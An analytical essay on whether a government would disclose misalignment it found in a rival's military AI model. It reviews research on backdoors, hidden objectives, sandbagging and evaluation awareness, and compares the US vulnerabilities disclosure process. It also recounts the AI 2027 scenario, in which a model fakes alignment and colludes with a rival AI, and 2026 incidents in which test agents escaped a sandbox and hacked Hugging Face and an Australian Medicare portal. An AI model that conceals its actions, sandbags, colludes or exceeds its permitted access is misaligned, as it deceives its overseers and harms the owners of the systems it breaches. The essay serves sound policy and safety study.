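# Whether a State Would Disclose Evidence of Misalignment Found in a Rival's AI Model

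## What a government might find in a rival's AI model, and its choices

Armed forces and intelligence agencies have begun to use large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, and their adversaries have good reason to examine those models. An examiner might find that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its developers or operators intend. If the fault is dangerous, the model's owner would badly want to know about it. The examiner's government can keep quiet, exploit the fault, make it public or tell the owner. There is no public record of a government warning a rival about a hidden objective in the rival's model, so predictions rest on related cases and on argument.

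Such faults arise because engineers train these models on data and do not write their behaviour line by line. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes an agent that learned to run obstacle courses in which a coin always lay at the far right. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand edge. It had learned to go right, which during training looked the same as learning to fetch the coin. Most misalignment is similarly undramatic. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts ordinary errors at one end of a scale and lasting malign goals at the other, and notes that no study has yet shown a deployed frontier model with such goals.

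### Three kinds of finding

A backdoor is planted behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present, such as a phrase or a company's name. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine Chinese intelligence officers planting poisoned examples in public code repositories, so that an American coding agent trained on them writes exploitable bugs only when it works on American software. A disloyal employee, a third country or the model owner's own government could also plant a backdoor. In principle, only whoever planted the backdoor knows the trigger.

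That exclusivity has limits. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a planter who works only by labelling training examples according to whether they should trigger the backdoor. Training on those examples is itself a way of learning the trigger rule, so anyone who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the planter used can repeat the procedure and recover the rule. A rule too hard to learn could not have been planted this way. However, the weights do not supply the examples, and the proof does not cover a planter who writes to the weights directly or controls the randomness of training.

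A model can develop a hidden objective, meaning a goal it acts on but does not reveal in ordinary use or testing, without anyone planting it. Training reinforces whatever scores well, and sometimes looking successful scores as well as succeeding. CNAS describes a robot arm, trained on human ratings to grasp objects, that learned to place itself between the object and the camera. Nobody holds a secret trigger for a fault like this. The condition that brings it out may arise by accident in the owner's operations, and the owner may not know the fault exists.

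A secret loyalty is a planted disposition to covertly advance the interests of one person or state. It falls between a backdoor and an objective the model developed on its own. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) places secret loyalties on a spectrum with backdoors: the wider the range of situations that activates the behaviour, the less it resembles a fixed trigger with a fixed result. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the situational awareness and agency for a fully developed secret loyalty.

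The most obvious finding is misconduct, such as a model, or an agent built on it, entering a system without authorization, copying itself elsewhere or leaving an action out of its log. The misconduct alone does not reveal its cause, which may be a backdoor, a hidden objective or a mistake.

Suppose state A obtains the weights, or trained parameters, of a model that state B uses for military logistics and cyber work. A's testers run the model in mock supply depots and networks. Most of the time it does what it should and reports what it did, but under certain conditions it takes steps that it conceals from its operators. A does not know whether someone planted this behaviour or training produced it, or whether B has noticed. Either the US or China could be A or B. According to CNAS, the People's Liberation Army wants Chinese language models throughout its command and intelligence systems,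 and a US defence strategy of January 2026 ranks slow adoption as a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

### Routes to a finding

State A stole its copy of the model, but it could have learned of the fault in other ways. How it learned determines both what it can test and what it reveals by disclosing the fault.

| Route | What it lets A's testers do | What A gives away by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
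| Downloading open weights | Run, alter and retrain the model without limit | Almost nothing, except perhaps its testing methods |
| Querying a public service | Ask questions through the owner's filters | The accounts it used, which the owner can close |
| Stealing the weights | Everything open weights allow, usually without the owner's instructions and tools | The break-in, and its rough date, since the model version dates the theft |
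| Intercepting reports | Read what the owner's own engineers concluded | The channel it is reading |
| An informant | Ask follow-up questions, including how the owner trained the model | A person, who may go to prison or worse |
| An agent caught in A's own networks | Study records of real conduct | What A's defenders can see |

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the easiest case, and they have already produced a public example. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security firm CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 50 coding tasks with varying irrelevant details about the customer and collected 30,250 responses. Without such details, the model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. (CrowdStrike calls that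 an increase of almost 50%, but its own figures give 43%.) The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, often after planning a full answer in its reasoning. Publishing these results exposed no source, because anyone can rerun the tests on the same weights.

A state that finds a fault by testing stolen weights can sometimes disclose it without revealing the theft. If B's military model was built from an openly released one, A may be able to reproduce the fault in the public version and discuss only that. If A instead learned of the fault from an intercept or an informant, it can protect its source this way only if the tip leads its testers to something they can find independently.

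### How far access carries the testers

Researchers have tried to measure how much testers can discover about a model, and with which methods. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit flaws in how its trainers scored it and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then looked for the problem without knowing what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Lamerton and Roger report that testers in that work could recover hidden objectives with tools for reading a model's internal activity, but not by asking the model directly.

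Three out of four is an encouraging result for state A, but a harder game later the same year went much worse. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, or hiding ability, by underperforming on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant to confuse the searchers. The searching team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It judged only one model correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. It then got 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models. A single worked example of a test question was often enough to bring back the hidden ability, and the team caught the sandbagger it had missed,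 but it still judged only two of the five models correctly. One honest model also improved under retraining, so the team continued to accuse it.

Having the weights lets a government retrain the model, which a public service normally doesn't allow, but the other advantages are less clear. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an automated investigator try to identify them. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, which is about the closest published case to state A's problem. Using only ordinary chat, the investigator named the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Tools that read or altered the model's internals helped on some models and hurt on others. The success rate was highest, at 58%, with a tool in which a helper model wrote many opening passages for the target to continue as raw text, outside the chat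 format. On the hardest group of models, which were trained on demonstrations of the behaviour and then trained not to confess it, the investigator averaged 22.2% across all tools. The scoring was generous, since a run counted as a success if any of ten guesses was right. Even so, a government could probably do better in some ways, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that stronger ones have since overtaken, and a government would also use human investigators.

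Lamerton and Roger's result should worry a state inspecting a rival's model more. They trained three sizes of the Qwen model to push users with extreme views towards violence or sabotage that would benefit one particular politician, and to behave normally otherwise. Scripted questioning detected the loyalty 0% of the time, even when the auditors knew the condition that activated it. Detection rose only when they knew which politician the model served, and then to 17% at most. Checking the training data identified the poisoned examples, though with lower precision when they made up a smaller share of the data. State A stole the weights but not the training data, so it cannot run the check that worked best in this experiment.

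### How strong the evidence can be

A can be nearly certain about the model's conduct because it can rerun a scenario thousands of times and count how often a behavior occurs. If the model leaves steps out of its reports in 30% of runs under one condition and in none without it, the finding will hold up if challenged.

Testing for backdoors gives more lopsided evidence, because a tester who finds the trigger can demonstrate the fault at will, while one who finds none has learned little. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes recovering a trigger word from the weights alone, without running the model, in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. The models were tiny, and the method failed when the planter trained the backdoor to evade it. Microsoft's scanner looks for memorised poisoned training data in text sampled from a suspect model. According to *Compositional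 Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it was tested only on models of up to 14 billion parameters, against 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that when the trigger was a theme with no fixed wording, only one of 512 samples related to it. In theory, some backdoors can escape any efficient test, even one with access to the complete model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes such backdoors under standard cryptographic assumptions, though in classifiers, which are simpler than language models.

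A model may also recognize that someone is testing it, which is called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and in each closed-source family the newest model did best. The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test is thinner, but worrying. CNAS reports that on some misalignment tests Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated over 80% of the time that it might be under test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic, its developer, suppressed the internal features linked to that awareness, the model misbehaved more.

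B's model might recognise A's mock depots as staged, so good behaviour there would not rule out misalignment. Bad behaviour is also open to dispute, because a model that takes the depots for a simulation may act as if nothing it does has consequences. Having the weights helps here too, because A can suppress the awareness and rerun the test, as Anthropic did, while someone querying a public service cannot. The method extends beyond Anthropic's own models. Experiments on 37 open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also found internal signals of awareness that researchers could turn up or down.

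The hardest task is telling a planted fault from an accidental one. Microsoft warns that tampering and innocent failures can both produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) showed that without knowledge of how the training data is structured, a planted backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs there naturally. CrowdStrike met this problem when it studied DeepSeek's insecure code. It said it lacked the information to explain the code, but it thought deliberate planting unlikely and suggested that training the model to follow Communist Party values had taught it to associate certain names with bad things, with worse code as a side effect. State A can likewise tell B what the model does and under which conditions, but to accuse somebody of planting the behaviour it would need evidence from outside the model,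 such as information from an informant.

### The choices

A can keep the finding secret and go on studying it, which has few drawbacks for A at first and leaves B's forces relying on a model that deceives them. A can also exploit the finding, for example by waiting until B depends on accurate supply figures and then creating the conditions in which the model hides its actions. The United States already has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose ordinary software flaws that its agencies discover. A can tell its allies, which adds testers and protects any ally that runs a related model, but also adds people who might leak the finding. A can privately warn B's government or the model's developer, describing either the whole fault or only the symptom. A can also publish the finding, which informs everyone, including B, and cannot be undone.

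A combination of these options is probably more realistic than any one alone. A could warn B and publish after B has had time to repair the model, or describe the symptom while keeping the theft secret. It could also study the fault for six months and then decide, but the secret loses value over time because B may find the fault without help or unknowingly remove it by retraining the model. B will also want to check any claim before acting on it, and the proof most likely to persuade B, a recorded run of its own military model, would reveal that its weights had been stolen.

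## The case that a state would keep the finding secret and use it

Staying silent has almost no downside for state A on the day it discovers the fault in B's model. A doesn't have to persuade anyone, explain how it got the weights or agree on wording with its allies. The argument for staying quiet is mostly about incentives, and many people in a defence ministry would probably find it obvious.

### What A gains by staying quiet

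Because A knows when B's logistics model conceals its steps, A knows when B's commanders are reading false supply figures. Even without tampering with the model, A's analysts could then estimate B's readiness better than B can. A might also use the fault to mislead B, or save it to make the system fail when B needs it most. The finding becomes more useful as B gives the model more work, so A has a reason to wait, and it would be far more useful in war than in peacetime.

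A warning would give this up and also help B. B's engineers would get the results of months of testing by a rival's best people, along with some idea of how A tests models. The repair might also speed up B's adoption of the model. Officers who only half trust a model have a person check its figures, but they might let it run by itself once a rival has inspected it and its worst fault has been fixed.

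A state is also unlikely to be punished for staying silent. No treaty specifically obliges a government to report a fault in another state's AI model. If B's depots run out of supplies, outsiders will blame B's engineers and probably never learn that A knew about the fault. Officials in A also risk more by arguing for a warning than by arguing for silence. An official who argued for a warning would have to answer for it when B's army fielded a better model, while one who argued for silence would have to answer only if the fault did serious damage and somebody leaked the file.

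Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, made a similar argument about ordinary software flaws in a 2017 White House statement, *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent*. He called disclosing every flaw "tantamount to unilateral disarmament" because adversaries would keep finding and exploiting flaws themselves. He also thought withholding every flaw was irresponsible, but said that many nations do so and that he knew of none that discloses every flaw.

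However, A might not be able to use the finding for long. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* cites a 2017 study by RAND, an American research institute, of one set of software flaws, which generally lasted seven years or more before somebody disclosed them or the maker accidentally removed them. Developers retrain and replace AI models much more often than that, so a finding about one version might be worthless within months. A could count on a longer advantage only if the fault came from data or training methods that B keeps reusing.

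### What disclosure would expose

If A tells B, A could also lose its way of learning about B's models. *Secrets in Global Governance*, by the political scientists Carnegie and Carson, explains why governments so often keep secret their proof that other governments have broken international rules. Disclosure brings "incrimination benefits", the political gains from proving a violation, but it may also bring "adaptation costs", the harm that follows when others learn from the disclosure and change their behaviour. A government that faces both has what they call a disclosure dilemma. Leaving out the sensitive details doesn't solve the dilemma, because a claim without its evidence is hard to believe from a government with reasons to lie.

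A 2018 draft of the book's theory chapter gives several examples. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials kept quiet, even though they recognised that publicity would help other countries stop and punish Pakistan. In the mid-1990s Washington helped establish and fund a war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, then refused to give it intelligence linking top leaders to the atrocities.

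Governments that disclose intelligence sometimes regret it. When Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, Serbian leaders destroyed the graves. After the United States published pictures of Soviet missiles in Cuba, a 1963 memo written for the CIA's director complained that the Soviets would "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

Carnegie and Carson point out that a state loses little by disclosing intelligence when the target cannot change its behaviour or already knows how the state collects information. This applies to a fault in an open-weight model. But if the fault were found in stolen military weights, disclosure would lead B to look for the leak, close it and probably tighten security around every later model.

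Carnegie and Carson's theory predicts silence even more strongly for misalignment than for war crimes. A state whose model has a hidden objective has broken no international rule, so a rival that exposed it would gain little beyond embarrassing it. In the theory, a state that would be harmed by disclosing and would gain little by incriminating its rival has no dilemma and keeps quiet. But the theory leaves out the benefit of preventing an accident. That omission is reasonable in a theory about rule-breaking, but it makes the theory weaker evidence about AI than it first seems.

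Carnegie and Carson argue, however, that a state can disclose a finding without exposing its secret evidence, by giving the evidence to an international organisation that checks it and announces only its conclusion. After the Yugoslav tribunal developed procedures for protecting intelligence, the United States shared key material, and prosecutors indicted Slobodan Milošević and other leaders. According to their book, almost half of international organisations have some process for handling confidential information. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) makes the same argument about nuclear intelligence. AI has no established equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency to which A could take its evidence.

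### How the United States decides about software flaws

The closest thing to an official answer is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), the American procedure for deciding whether to disclose ordinary software flaws. The government created the process in 2010 and kept its existence secret until 2014. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that until 2013 only the National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed its flaws, and did so internally rather than through the required process. Demands for openness grew after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA attack tools in 2016, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017).

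The current U.S. rules are in the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually called the VEP charter. The default is to disclose a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

An agency that finds a flaw notifies a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends disclosing or withholding it. The secretariat has one business day to alert the other agencies, which then have five to say whether the decision affects them. If the agencies cannot agree, the question goes to the Equities Review Board. Ten departments and agencies sit on the board, including the CIA and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, State and Commerce. The board votes if it cannot reach consensus, and an agency that objects to the result can appeal to the National Security Council.

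After a decision to disclose a flaw, the agency that found it tells the vendor, within seven business days if possible. The board reviews each withheld flaw every year until it is disclosed or becomes public. If agencies learn that criminals or foreign states are exploiting a withheld flaw, the board must reconsider quickly.

The charter also allows intermediate options. The government can tell certain organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, limit its own use of the flaw, inform allied governments at a classified level, or let the vendor know indirectly. A's choices are quite similar. For example, it could inform B indirectly by describing only the symptom or by showing the fault in a related public model.

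Under the charter, agencies don't have to submit a flaw to the board if they hold it under an agreement with a partner, such as a seller or a foreign government, or if it is connected with sensitive operations. A classified annex contains the details. The agency reports these flaws to the board's chair, and the other members learn only how many there are.

### Running the logistics model through Annex B

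Annex B of the charter lists the questions that agencies should weigh, in four groups: defence, intelligence and operations, commerce, and international partnerships. The table covers the case where the United States is state A and the model belongs to the Chinese military. It goes through the questions in order, with closely related ones together.

| Question in Annex B, shortened | Answer for the logistics model | Favours |
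|---|---|---|
| Where and how widely do people use the product? | Inside the Chinese armed forces | Withholding |
| How many products or versions have the flaw? | Perhaps several, if the model grew out of an openly released one | Disclosure, if Americans run a relative |
| Would threat actors exploit it, and what access would they need? | Probably, but against China, and they would need a way to influence what the model sees | Withholding |
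| Is exploiting the flaw enough by itself to cause harm? | Possibly, since the model acts as well as advises | Disclosure |
| How likely are others to find it? | Unlikely in the military version, likelier in a public relative | Withholding |
| How much do users rely on the product, and how severe is the flaw? | Heavily, and severe, but the users are Chinese forces | Withholding |
| What would a threat actor gain? | Much the same advantage as the United States | Neither |
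| Could adversaries study a patch and attack unpatched systems? | Hardly, because one owner controls every copy | Disclosure |
| Would enough Americans install the patch to outweigh educating attackers? | No American runs this model | No answer |
| Can settings or existing good practice contain the flaw? | Yes, if China knew which duties to take away from the model | Disclosure |
| Would the vendor fix it, and would users apply the fix? | Only if the Chinese military believed the claim, but then it could replace every copy | Unclear |
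| Could the United States detect others exploiting it? | Rarely, inside Chinese networks | Neither |
| Does it have intelligence or military value, now or later? | None demonstrated, potentially a great deal | Withholding |
| Does it help against priority targets or protect troops? | Yes | Withholding |
| Do other means offer the same benefit? | Some, probably worse ones | Withholding |
| Would disclosure reveal sources or methods? | Yes, the theft of the weights | Withholding |
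| What would disclosure do to relations with industry? | Little, unless an American firm built on the same model | Neither |
| What would it do to international relations? | China would learn of the theft and also receive a warning | Unclear |

The questions about intelligence and operations apply directly to the example, and the answers to nearly all of them favour secrecy. The case for disclosing a software flaw normally rests on the defensive questions. A flaw in a widely used operating system, for example, endangers American hospitals and banks, so telling the vendor protects Americans. Those questions carry little weight here because B's military is both the vendor and the only customer.

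The defensive questions would apply in full to a model that Americans use. For example, the insecure code that CrowdStrike found DeepSeek-R1 producing could end up in American software.

The question about educating attackers also has a different answer for a private warning, which informs only B, than for publication. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports Google data on a flaw in remote-access software found by an AI research agent. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the public announcement, and five more groups within seven. That is an extreme case, since Google observed attackers exploiting only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. But B would probably need more than four days to retrain and retest a military model, and any third country could try to exploit a published fault during that time.

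The more serious gap is in how Annex B describes harm. Its questions cover what a threat actor could do with a flaw, what access that actor would need and what it would gain. None covers harm that the flawed system could do on its own. A hole in a router does nothing until somebody uses it, but a model with a hidden objective may conceal its actions or enter networks without authorization, with no attacker involved. The emergency review has the same gap, because it is triggered by outsiders exploiting the flaw.

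The yearly review suits the example somewhat better because it would force the board to look again as B gave the model more duties, though B could replace the model within a year.

The board might never see the case. The U.S. Government charter covers vulnerabilities in information systems, and an agency could argue that a bad objective is a defect of behaviour rather than a vulnerability. It could also invoke the exemption for sensitive operations, which would surely cover stealing a rival's military model. Either way, the agency that stole the weights would decide, and State and Commerce would have no vote. This seems the most likely path for a real finding, and it favours secrecy.

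### Disclosure in practice, in the United States and China

American officials have long claimed that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws that go through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a half-page document from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), is the only official public count. It reports 39 disclosures for fiscal year 2023, of which 29 were first submissions and 10 were reconsiderations of flaws from earlier years. ODNI doesn't know how many of these flaws vendors have patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

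The count cannot confirm the 90% claim, because the number of flaws withheld that year is secret. If 29 disclosures were 90% of that year's first submissions, agencies kept about three flaws. At that rate, they would need more than three years to accumulate the ten older flaws that the board released in 2023. The figures could still be consistent, since the government may have found more flaws in earlier years, or the 90% may include flaws that it disclosed on a later review. But they suggest that more flaws remain secret than the percentage implies. The percentage also excludes exempt flaws, and a stolen model would probably fall into that category.

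According to Zero Day, Congress has put only the reporting duty into law, so a president can change the rest, including the default of disclosing flaws. Jason Healey of Columbia University told the publication he could easily imagine a new default of keeping flaws secret unless there was a reason to disclose them.

AI is also changing the case for keeping ordinary software flaws secret. Help Net Security reports that monthly public disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Daniel (2026) argues in *After the Flood* that the expected surge in flaws requires the United States to change how it retains them for offensive operations. The Trump administration has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which checks software flaws discovered by AI and passes them to vendors, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. That description does not include hidden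 objectives in AI models.

A vendor that receives a report may still not act on it. According to *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (2026), a security company's commentary published by Federal News Network, under 1% of the flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model have been fully patched. If friendly vendors are this slow to fix ordinary bugs, the board has little reason to assume that a hostile one would promptly repair a model.

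China's rules direct information about security flaws to the state. Provisions in force since 1 September 2021 require a company that learns of a flaw in its own network product to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. They also forbid giving details of an unpublished flaw to any overseas organisation or person except the product's maker. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, adds provisions on AI governance, powers to enforce the law abroad and fines of up to $1.4 million per violation, according to Federal News Network.

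Under the exception for the maker, a Chinese laboratory could lawfully tell an American developer about a hidden objective in the developer's model, provided officials treated it as a product flaw. But the 2021 provisions place duties on companies and researchers, and do not oblige the state to pass on what it learns. China has published no counterpart to the VEP charter, so if a Chinese intelligence agency made the discovery, there would be no public rule for predicting whether it would disclose it. The agency would have the same incentives as an American one.

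### A scenario in which the US does both

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known fictional treatment, the state that finds the misalignment warns its rival first and exploits the finding later. The story is about superhuman AI and has two endings. This episode comes from the more hopeful one, in which the American side has slowed down to make its own AI safe. In June 2028 the American system, Safer-4, strongly suspects that its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats tell the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and say they can prove it if China hands over the weights. China's leaders suspect a trick and refuse.

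The Americans then offer tests that China can run in its own data centres. The Chinese have older models build and run the tests, and the results show no problem. The diplomats suggest that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, and the conversation makes no progress.

In July DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4 and admits, in terms it could deny if China found out, that it is completely misaligned. It offers to betray China in exchange for resources in space. The two systems make a deal and write a decoy treaty for public use. Safer-4 reports the whole discussion accurately to the White House, while DeepCent-2 gives China only the decoy story. Both governments sign. The White House now knows for certain what its diplomats had only suspected, but in the scenario it makes no further attempt to convince China. According to a footnote, swearing to it under a lie detector would not work,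 because China would trust neither American detectors nor its own. In 2030 China's AI systems sabotage the government's efforts to suppress protests, and the Communist Party falls.

The story lends the case for secrecy some support. The Americans disclosed when they had only a suspicion, but when they got a stronger finding, they also had a chance to profit from it and took it. The story is fiction, though, and much of its outcome depends on Safer-4 being more powerful than DeepCent-2 and loyal to its owners. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe much of the scenario as guesswork and present it as a forecast, not a recommendation. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the same team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out what the team thinks should happen, including a verified deal between the United States and China.

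### If the fault causes a disaster first

A can gain from silence only if the fault does no serious damage until A wants it to. That is a fair assumption for a planted backdoor, since few people know the trigger, but a much weaker one for a hidden objective, because B's ordinary operations may bring out the behaviour before A wants it to appear. B would then probably withdraw the model, and A would lose its advantage. B might also go into a crisis believing the model's false supply figures and take risks it would otherwise have avoided, in which case A would face a war that an honest model might have prevented.

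A might also fail to keep the finding secret. The NSA held its attack tools for its own use until the Shadow Brokers leaked them. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the 2017 charter followed wide-scale attacks on victims in the United States and abroad that used classified hacking tools the government had lost control of. A leaked file on B's model would let a third country set off the fault, and B might well blame A.

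A defender of secrecy can answer that A could watch the model and warn B if the danger grew. To do that, A would have to keep its access and recognise the danger in time, even though the model conceals what it does. The warning would also come when B had most reason to think it a trick. Meanwhile, A's own developers may be using the training method that produced the fault, and agencies that guard the secret closely would have trouble telling them.

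The risk A takes by waiting depends on what the model can do. If the worst it can do is report a false stock count in a Chinese depot, A risks little. But B also uses the model for cyber work, and a model that enters networks without authorization could enter A's. A would then have to weigh an intelligence advantage that may last months against how likely the damage is and how much of it would fall on A.

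## The case that a state would warn its rival in private

If B's cyber agents can get into A's networks, a fault in B's model endangers A too. An agent acting outside its instructions can enter any system that its connections and any passwords it finds let it reach, in any country. A can defend its own networks, but it cannot control copies running on B's computers. B can withdraw the model, read the logs and search for anything the agents left behind, but it will do so only if it knows about the fault, and it is less likely to know if the model conceals its actions. A may therefore have the one piece of information B needs to stop the danger. Telling B would mean giving up some secrets and an intelligence advantage, but a serious accident could do A far more harm.

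A also has reasons to warn B privately. Doing so gives B time to repair the model before a third country can try to exploit it, and lets B's leaders act without admitting that a rival understood their model better than they did.

The same reasoning favours warning early. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how easily they could reverse each one. Releasing an autonomous model gets the worst rating, "almost impossible" to reverse. Even after deleting a dangerous model, its owner may be unable to prove to other states that no copy survives, since the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable hard drive. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and Barnett has far more dangerous systems in mind than a logistics model that hides steps from its operators. But if A expects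 B's later models to be more capable and to inherit the fault, it has a reason to warn B now.

### Agents that reached outsiders in 2026

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 support the claim about borders. Both involved agents that the American company OpenAI was testing internally.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI (2026), it had turned off the filters that normally block such work, and the test environment could reach the outside world only through a service that fetched software packages. The agents found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the test answers, and they broke into its production systems to get them. Along the way, they used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. *Hugging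 Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents launched the attack from an unsecured endpoint belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, another technology company.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing whose AI agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, said that it could not identify the model behind the attack and had reported the attack to law enforcement. According to a Reuters investigation (The Straits Times, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*), the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, OpenAI staff noticed signs of it in their own logs on 18 and 19 July, and the two companies first spoke on or around 20 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* gives roughly the same delay. Reuters' sources said OpenAI realised that its agents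 were responsible only after Hugging Face's notice, but OpenAI says its own security team discovered the activity. OpenAI also told Reuters that the report contained inaccuracies, but did not say what they were.

The other incident affected a foreign government. On 19 June, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister said the agent was refused and decided to "scale the fence". It retrieved non-public files, though OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records.

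Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show that news of the breach spread slowly. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to a mailbox for public tip-offs, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Australia's signals intelligence agency learned of the breach on 15 September and the prime minister's office on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long". ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports OpenAI's explanation that it had spent the time validating and investigating the facts.

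Neither case was a warning between rival states. In both, a developer told the owner of a system what the developer's own agents had done, and the only foreign government involved was an American ally. A would instead be telling a rival about a fault in the rival's own model, and the rival might use the information against A. OpenAI also may not have been required to disclose the Hugging Face break-in, which Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, say arguably fell outside the state reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois. They want the United States to share information about AI incidents with its close allies, and they do not extend the proposal to rivals.

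The incidents also did little damage. Australian ministers called the Medicare breach minor, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira noted that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result. The agents were apparently taking forbidden shortcuts to finish tasks that people had given them, which is misconduct but far less serious than pursuing a hidden objective. Predicting a disaster therefore means extrapolating to systems that are more capable or have more dangerous jobs. That isn't unreasonable for B's model. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyberattack tasks for a test, whereas a military would presumably want it reduced permanently so that the model would carry out attacks when ordered.

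The two cases differ on whether the agent's owner is best placed to stop it. Hugging Face ended the attack on its servers without OpenAI's help. Services Australia apparently learned of its breach from the email, so if anyone knew during those 83 days, it was the party holding the agent's logs. A warning would matter most in a case like the second, where the victim notices nothing and the owner has to look for the breach.

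B's government may need the help more than one would expect. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that leading AI companies in both the United States and China do not give their governments the information that an incident line would need. China's government has a lot of power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical staff. A foreign intelligence service with a copy of a model could easily know something about it that the home government doesn't.

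### What rivals could safely tell each other

Some researchers already favour limited exchange between the United States and China. They have routine exchanges in mind, but their reasoning partly applies to a secret finding about a military model.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". He doubts that the two countries can agree on binding limits, and expects each to reduce risks for its own reasons. They could still tell each other about some emerging threats and share good ways to detect dangerous abilities, including a model's ability to evade its human operators. Sheehan does not ask either side to trust the other, but he thinks officials who meet regularly can judge whether their counterparts understand a risk, even if they cannot judge whether those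 counterparts will keep a promise. He also argues that the United States should walk away if China offers safety work only in return for access to American chips. By the same logic, A should not ask for anything in return for its warning, since B would then have reason to think that A had invented the fault to get it.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons a state might help a rival. Some risks cross borders and no state can manage them alone, which is why the United States and China have agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency. A state that leads in a technology may also share a safety measure because it benefits from the rival's safety, as the United States did when it described locks for nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union. The paper then names four risks of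 cooperating with a rival on AI safety. It is about joint research, so the answers in the table below extend its criteria to disclosing evidence of misalignment, which it does not discuss.

| Risk of cooperating | If A only describes the fault | If A also explains its tests or a repair |
|---|---|---|
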